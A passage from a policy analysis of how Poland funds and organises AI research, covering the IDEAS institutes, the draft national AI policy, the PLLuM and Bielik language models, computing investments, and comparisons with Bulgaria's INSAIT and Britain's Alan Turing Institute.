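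The institute started small, entering the court register on 15 April 2025 with its initial PLN 20 million and rooms in the digital affairs ministry's building. The company had spent PLN 35.0 million in its last full year. The science ministry's research subsidy added PLN 1.39 million in 2025 (Ministerstwo Nauki i Szkolnictwa Wyższego, *o wysokości subwencji ze środków finansowych na utrzymanie i rozwój potencjału badawczego*, 2025), and two ministry notices (Ministerstwo Nauki i Szkolnictwa Wyższego, 2026) add up to the same amount for 2026.

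The members of parliament had asked how the government would measure the institute's performance over its first three years, and whether it would set targets for papers, deployments or commercialisation. Standerski replied, without naming any targets, that the grant agreement contained goals for 2025 and that the institute was working on a strategy for later years. The institute was then eleven weeks old, so the lack of a long-term plan was understandable. But the ministries were taking the same risk as NCBR, which had run into trouble by funding a company before working out what to measure.

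The evidence from 2026 is about hiring, not results. In July, Sankowski was still director and was advertising for a professor of cybersecurity. A second advert, Instytut Badawczy IDEAS's *Konkurs na stanowisko naukowe* (2026), was for a professor on a team working on learning in control, graphs and networks. The company had set up a team with almost the same name in 2023, which suggests at least one of its lines of research has moved to the institute. The digital affairs ministry put the institute's staff management on its list of inspections for 2026.

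Akces says that the new institute has no connection with the company's activities. NIK had told NCBR to set commercialisation targets for the company, or whatever body emerged from the merger, in proportion to the public money spent on it. That recommendation now applies to Akces, which has inherited the company without the people who led its research. It does not cover Sankowski's institute, which answers to other ministries.

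## How a mid-sized state can build its own AI capacity

People who call for "independent" Polish AI mean two different things. Some want the country to rely less on foreign companies for models, chips and cloud services. The scientists who defended Sankowski were more worried about interference by ministers. These aims can conflict, because few buyers other than the state will pay for Polish substitutes for foreign products, and governments usually want a say in the work they fund.

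Complaints about foreign suppliers have grown louder. *Wielka chmura, mały rozum. Jak polskie państwo robi autosabotaż*, published by Spider's Web in July 2026, reported on a study by the think tank Polska Sieć Ekonomii, which found that the state was making itself more dependent on these suppliers. An association of Polish cloud companies, whose members would gain if the state bought more at home, had commissioned the study.

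### The national AI policy

Poland adopted its first national AI policy in December 2020. The digital affairs ministry consulted the public on a replacement in mid-2025 and received about 1,000 proposed changes. It issued a new draft in April 2026. Rada Ministrów's *Uchwała w sprawie ustanowienia „Polityki rozwoju sztucznej inteligencji”* (2026), the draft cabinet resolution, would repeal the 2020 policy, which stays in force until the new one takes effect. Firms were still commenting on the draft in June, when the cabinet adopted a broader plan, Rada Ministrów's *Strategia Cyfryzacji Państwa* (2026).

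Rada Ministrów's draft *Polityka rozwoju sztucznej inteligencji w Polsce do 2030 r.* aims to put Poland among the top 10 to 20 countries in three international AI rankings by 2030. Poland now ranks 36th, 34th and 24th. The draft also aims for 34% of small and medium-sized firms to use AI and for at least 1,000 public bodies to try out PLLuM, a family of Polish language models built by a publicly funded consortium.

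Some of the targets contradict each other. The target for graduates in AI-related subjects is an 80% increase in the text, but the table of indicators raises their number from 16,161 to 20,000 a year, an increase of 24%. For doctorates, the target is a 50% increase in the text but a doubling in the table, from 50 to 100 a year. The draft also sets Sankowski's new institute a target of launching ten initiatives by 2030 to keep outstanding scientists in Poland, which it could meet without retaining any.

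The digital affairs minister would coordinate the policy and report on it every year. A council of three ministries, two state financial institutions, NCBR and NCN would give opinions on spending. A separate commission, created by an act of July 2026, enforces the EU's AI rules. Parliament chose its first chair, Pamela Krzypkowska, in September. Rzeczpospolita's *Sejm* (2026) identifies her as a former department director at the digital affairs ministry, so the new regulator starts out with close ties to the ministry that writes the policy.

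The policy comes with no funding of its own. Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji's *Ocena skutków regulacji* (2026), the official impact assessment, lists zero effect on public spending in every year of the next decade and leaves funding to separate decisions. *Uwagi do Polityki rozwoju sztucznej inteligencji do 2030 roku* (2025), by the IT industry chamber PIIT, criticised an earlier version for lacking both measurable targets and adequate means of carrying it out. The new draft has dozens of indicators but still lacks adequate means of implementation.

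### Investing in researchers

Sankowski thought building AI capacity should start with people. While he still ran the company, he told Martyka in *Poland is facing challenges in the area of startups* that doctoral students earned too little for many to choose full-time research, especially in computing, where industry pays far more and often offers equally interesting work. The company had signed agreements with 11 doctoral schools to address this. He expected most of its graduates to leave to join firms or start their own, and saw this as good for the country.

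The best argument for concentrating top researchers in one autonomous institute is that it would help train new ones. A strong institute can offer students better pay and experienced supervisors, and have foreign scientists judge the results. Only about 50 people a year earn AI doctorates in Poland, so even a few good research groups could make a noticeable difference. In the draft policy, which uses similar reasoning, the new institute is expected to help train the next generation of university teachers.

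The number of researchers in the country grows only if the institute trains new ones or attracts them from abroad. If it mostly hires professors from Polish universities, as PIIT feared, it may leave the universities with fewer people to teach the students it needs.

### Two Polish language models

A second group wants Poland to build its own language models. Its best argument is control, because officials can run a downloaded model on Polish computers, keep citizens' documents in the country, and go on using the model if a foreign supplier raises prices or withdraws its service. The digital affairs ministry pays for PLLuM on these grounds, and PLLuM's developers add that companies have built most models mainly for English.

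Six research institutions, led by Wrocław University of Science and Technology, built the first PLLuM models in 2024. The group included NASK, Borowik's former employer. *PLLuM* (Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of Polish text with 140 billion tokens (words or parts of words), 77,000 sample instructions, and 100,000 examples that show a model which of several answers people prefer.

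The team took open models from the American company Meta and the French company Mistral and trained them further on Polish text. The first models, released in February 2025, had between 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, the numbers that are set during training. Copyright seriously limited the training data for the versions that firms may use commercially. The team trained those on only about 30 billion tokens of Polish, a fraction of what it used for the non-commercial versions.

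By April 2026 the state had spent PLN 33 million on language models, less than IDEAS NCBR spent in 2024 alone, and planned to add PLN 20–30 million a year. Public use of PLLuM is at an early stage. Gdynia was to be the first city to test it, in a municipal chatbot and a search tool for public notices. The ministry also planned to finish an assistant for mObywatel, the government's mobile app, by the end of 2025, but the April 2026 policy draft still lists this as a future step. In August 2026 officials were testing a legal assistant that finds relevant laws, writes notes with sources and removes personal data from documents. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Prawny asystent AI dla polskich urzędników* (2026), the prime minister's chancellery, the state's legal office and the ministries will be among the first to get it.

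Bielik, the other well-known Polish model, came from SpeakLeash, a foundation run largely by volunteers. It too has relied on public support, since they trained it on the supercomputers of Cyfronet, a public computing centre in Kraków. Like PLLuM, Bielik is built on a foreign model. Its developers enlarged a Mistral model from 7 billion to 11 billion parameters and continued training it. Anyone may use Bielik, including commercially.

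Bielik has improved quickly. The version in the *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) scored 43.26% on Polish exams for medical specialists, and the next one reached 50.21%, according to *Bielik 11B v3* (2026). A doctor needs 60% to pass. Much larger foreign open models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, had already scored higher than both versions.

The newer Bielik scored 71.83% on a test of Polish language and culture, which its developers describe as the best result of any open-source model. This is impressive for a model of its size, but the comparison leaves out the closed models that most people use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored well above that in 2025, and the leading companies have released stronger models since.

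In April 2026 the Bielik team published versions of its models with a new tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. A tokenizer designed for Polish needs fewer tokens for the same sentence, which makes the model cheaper to run. *Advancing Polish Language Modeling through Tokenizer Optimization* (2026) reports a small loss of quality, with the 11-billion-parameter model's score on a general Polish leaderboard falling from 65.93 to 64.11. For an office that handles thousands of routine letters, the savings could be worth that loss.

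Both projects adapt foreign models, so Poland is deciding how much Polish training to add to an import, not whether to choose a national model over an imported one. A new foreign base may outperform the finished model within months, but the Polish texts, sample instructions and experienced engineers will still be useful for the next attempt. That is a good reason to fund a modest yearly budget. The target of having 1,000 public bodies test PLLuM is harder to justify, because it commits them to a product before anyone knows whether it will be the best available. The ministry could instead ask them to test PLLuM and Bielik against the latest open models and keep whichever works best.

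### Computing power and the firms that might use it

Most of the new money is going into computing. Poland has two AI Factories, EU-backed centres that offer supercomputing and expert help to researchers and firms. Piast is in Poznań and Gaia, run by Cyfronet, is in Kraków. Both will work with a similar centre in Finland, where Poland already has a share in LUMI, one of Europe's most powerful supercomputers. The draft policy would increase the AI computing power available through PLGrid, the national supercomputing network, from 3 to 40 exaflops by 2030. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second.

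The government also wants a Baltic AI Gigafactory with Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia, a much larger centre with around 100,000 AI chips. In July 2026 the cabinet agreed to buy part of its capacity. Interia Biznes' *Polska zawalczy o gigafabrykę AI* (2026) put the purchase at EUR 100 million. Private consortia would design, finance, build and run the centre, at a cost of more than PLN 10 billion, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Europa buduje potęgę AI. Polska chce inwestycji wartej ponad 10 mld zł* (2026). The state would be an early customer covering about 4% of that cost. The chips would almost certainly be American designs, and the gigafactory would reduce Poland's reliance on foreign data centres without making it self-sufficient.

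Business groups are more interested in getting companies to use AI at all. In 2024 only 5.9% of Polish firms with at least ten employees did so, compared with 13.5% across the EU. Bankier.pl's *Przedsiębiorcy chcą „ulgi na adopcję AI”* (2026) reported that AI Chamber, an industry association, asked for tax relief for firms that adopt AI and for a short operational plan that business owners could understand. The best argument for this is that a factory or hospital can benefit from AI no matter who built it. The rules may also be holding firms back. In Nauka w Polsce's *Szefowa Komisji Rozwoju i Bezpieczeństwa AI* (2026), Krzypkowska says that most Polish companies do not understand them and that this is not entirely their fault.

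Tax relief alone would probably send much of the money to foreign suppliers. The science ministry has backed a scheme that gives Polish engineers a larger role. On 15 September 2026, thirteen universities and colleges, the Łukasiewicz network and a committee of the Polish Academy of Sciences set up CESAR, a centre for using AI in automation and robotics. A Łukasiewicz institute in Warsaw that makes military robots will coordinate it. The centre will focus on technology with military and civilian uses, such as autonomous vehicles, and will let firms test products before putting them into service.

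Deputy science minister Marek Gzik said the economy needed AI to be used as well as researched. Nauka w Polsce's *Centrum CESAR połączy kompetencje jednostek naukowych w zakresie AI, automatyzacji i robotyki* (2026) mentions no budget for the CESAR centre, whose members plan to apply for grants together.

### Joining forces in Europe

Sankowski wanted more state money for Polish research, but he told Martyka that Poland had no chance of competing alone with the United States or China. He thought Europe could compete if its governments acted decisively and worked together. Few European countries can afford experts in every field, and a shared programme lets a good group in Warsaw work with specialists elsewhere without moving.

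His institute has since joined such a programme. In November 2026 the European Laboratory for Artificial Intelligence won a European Commission contest to pilot a virtual institute that links existing research centres instead of building a new one. The University of Copenhagen leads 33 partners, including Oxford, Cambridge and the Swiss federal institutes of technology. The IDEAS Research Institute is the only Polish partner. Work begins on 1 January 2027, once the grant agreement is signed.

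Nauka w Polsce's *Instytut IDEAS współtworzy superlaboratorium AI z najlepszymi ośrodkami w Europie* (2026) gives the laboratory's starting budget as EUR 17 million over five years. Split equally, that is about EUR 100,000 a year per partner, enough for one or two researchers. Tomasz Trzciński, the institute's research director, expects access to joint European funding and to leading scientists elsewhere. The contacts may well be worth more than the initial grant, but Poland will still have to pay for nearly all its own research.

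### People or computing, one centre or many

The sums below cover different periods and can't simply be added together, but they show where the largest commitments are.

| Purpose | Public money |
|---|---|
| IDEAS NCBR, operating costs in 2024 | PLN 35.0 million |
| Polish language models, total by April 2026 | PLN 33 million |
| AI Factories, state budget | PLN 60 million in 2025 and PLN 162 million planned for 2026 |
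| Gigafactory, promised purchases | More than PLN 400 million |
| European laboratory, all partners | EUR 17 million over five years |

Demand for computing from AI work has grown. According to Cyfronet's figures in the draft policy, AI work took up 27% of the available PLGrid allocation in January 2024 and 54% in September 2025. But a state with money can buy or rent more computing within a year or two. Good research groups take longer to build, and IDEAS NCBR lost all of its research leaders in five months. A company training the largest models would need far more computing and people, but for research, people look like the scarcer resource, and Poland's spending doesn't reflect this.

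It is less clear whether those people should work in one place. The draft policy supports a central institute but also spreads investment widely. It names seven leading centres, two of them only from 2027, and promises programmes for 12 more cities and 34 smaller ones. A country with so few new AI doctorates cannot staff serious research groups in 53 places, though spreading the investment may be good regional policy.

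The Warsaw unit of ELLIS, the European AI network, is a possible compromise. It began at IDEAS NCBR and now operates at Sankowski's new institute, with the University of Warsaw and Warsaw University of Technology as co-hosts since December 2025. Researchers still have a main centre, but if another dispute made them leave, two large universities could keep the unit going.

### Bulgaria and Britain

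Bulgaria has a smaller economy than Poland but made a longer commitment to its AI institute, INSAIT. The government promised about $100 million over ten years when the institute opened in Sofia in 2022. That is roughly $10 million a year, only a little more than IDEAS NCBR cost in 2024. INSAIT belongs to Sofia University, and two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, helped set it up. Its founder, Martin Vechev, is a professor at ETH. INSAIT kept operating through four Bulgarian parliamentary elections in its first three years.

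INSAIT is less independent of foreign companies. Google and Amazon were among its early donors, and it built its Bulgarian language model, BgGPT, first on a Mistral model and later on Google's Gemma. It also owes much to Vechev's reputation and contacts, as IDEAS NCBR did to Sankowski's. Still, scientists had a better reason to join an institute inside a university, with money promised for a decade, than a company whose president needed a new mandate after one term.

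Britain's Alan Turing Institute came under government pressure even though it seemed better protected than IDEAS NCBR. Five universities and a public research council founded it in 2015 as a charity with its own trustees. In 2024 the council awarded it £100 million over five years, more than twice as much per year as IDEAS NCBR spent at its peak. In July 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, wrote to the institute's chair calling for new leadership and a focus on defence, national security and "sovereign capabilities". He added that the government might review the institute's long-term funding in 2026.

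The chief executive, Jean Innes, announced in September that she would step down, and the institute promised to do more defence work. Kyle moved to another department that same week. More than 90 employees had also criticised the institute's leaders, signing a letter of no confidence in late 2024, and some later complained to the charity regulator. A minister could reasonably have asked the trustees to deal with these complaints. Kyle went further and told them what the institute should study, and he justified this by the goal of independence from foreign suppliers.

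Charity status did not protect the Turing Institute from a minister who could threaten its budget. Polish ministers can assign tasks to Sankowski's institute directly, without such a threat. A ten-year grant with an outside scientific review halfway through would give the institute more protection, if ministers could not cut the money or change the research programme between reviews. Ministers could still buy military or administrative work under separate contracts, so the institute could refuse a project without risking the salaries of its other researchers.
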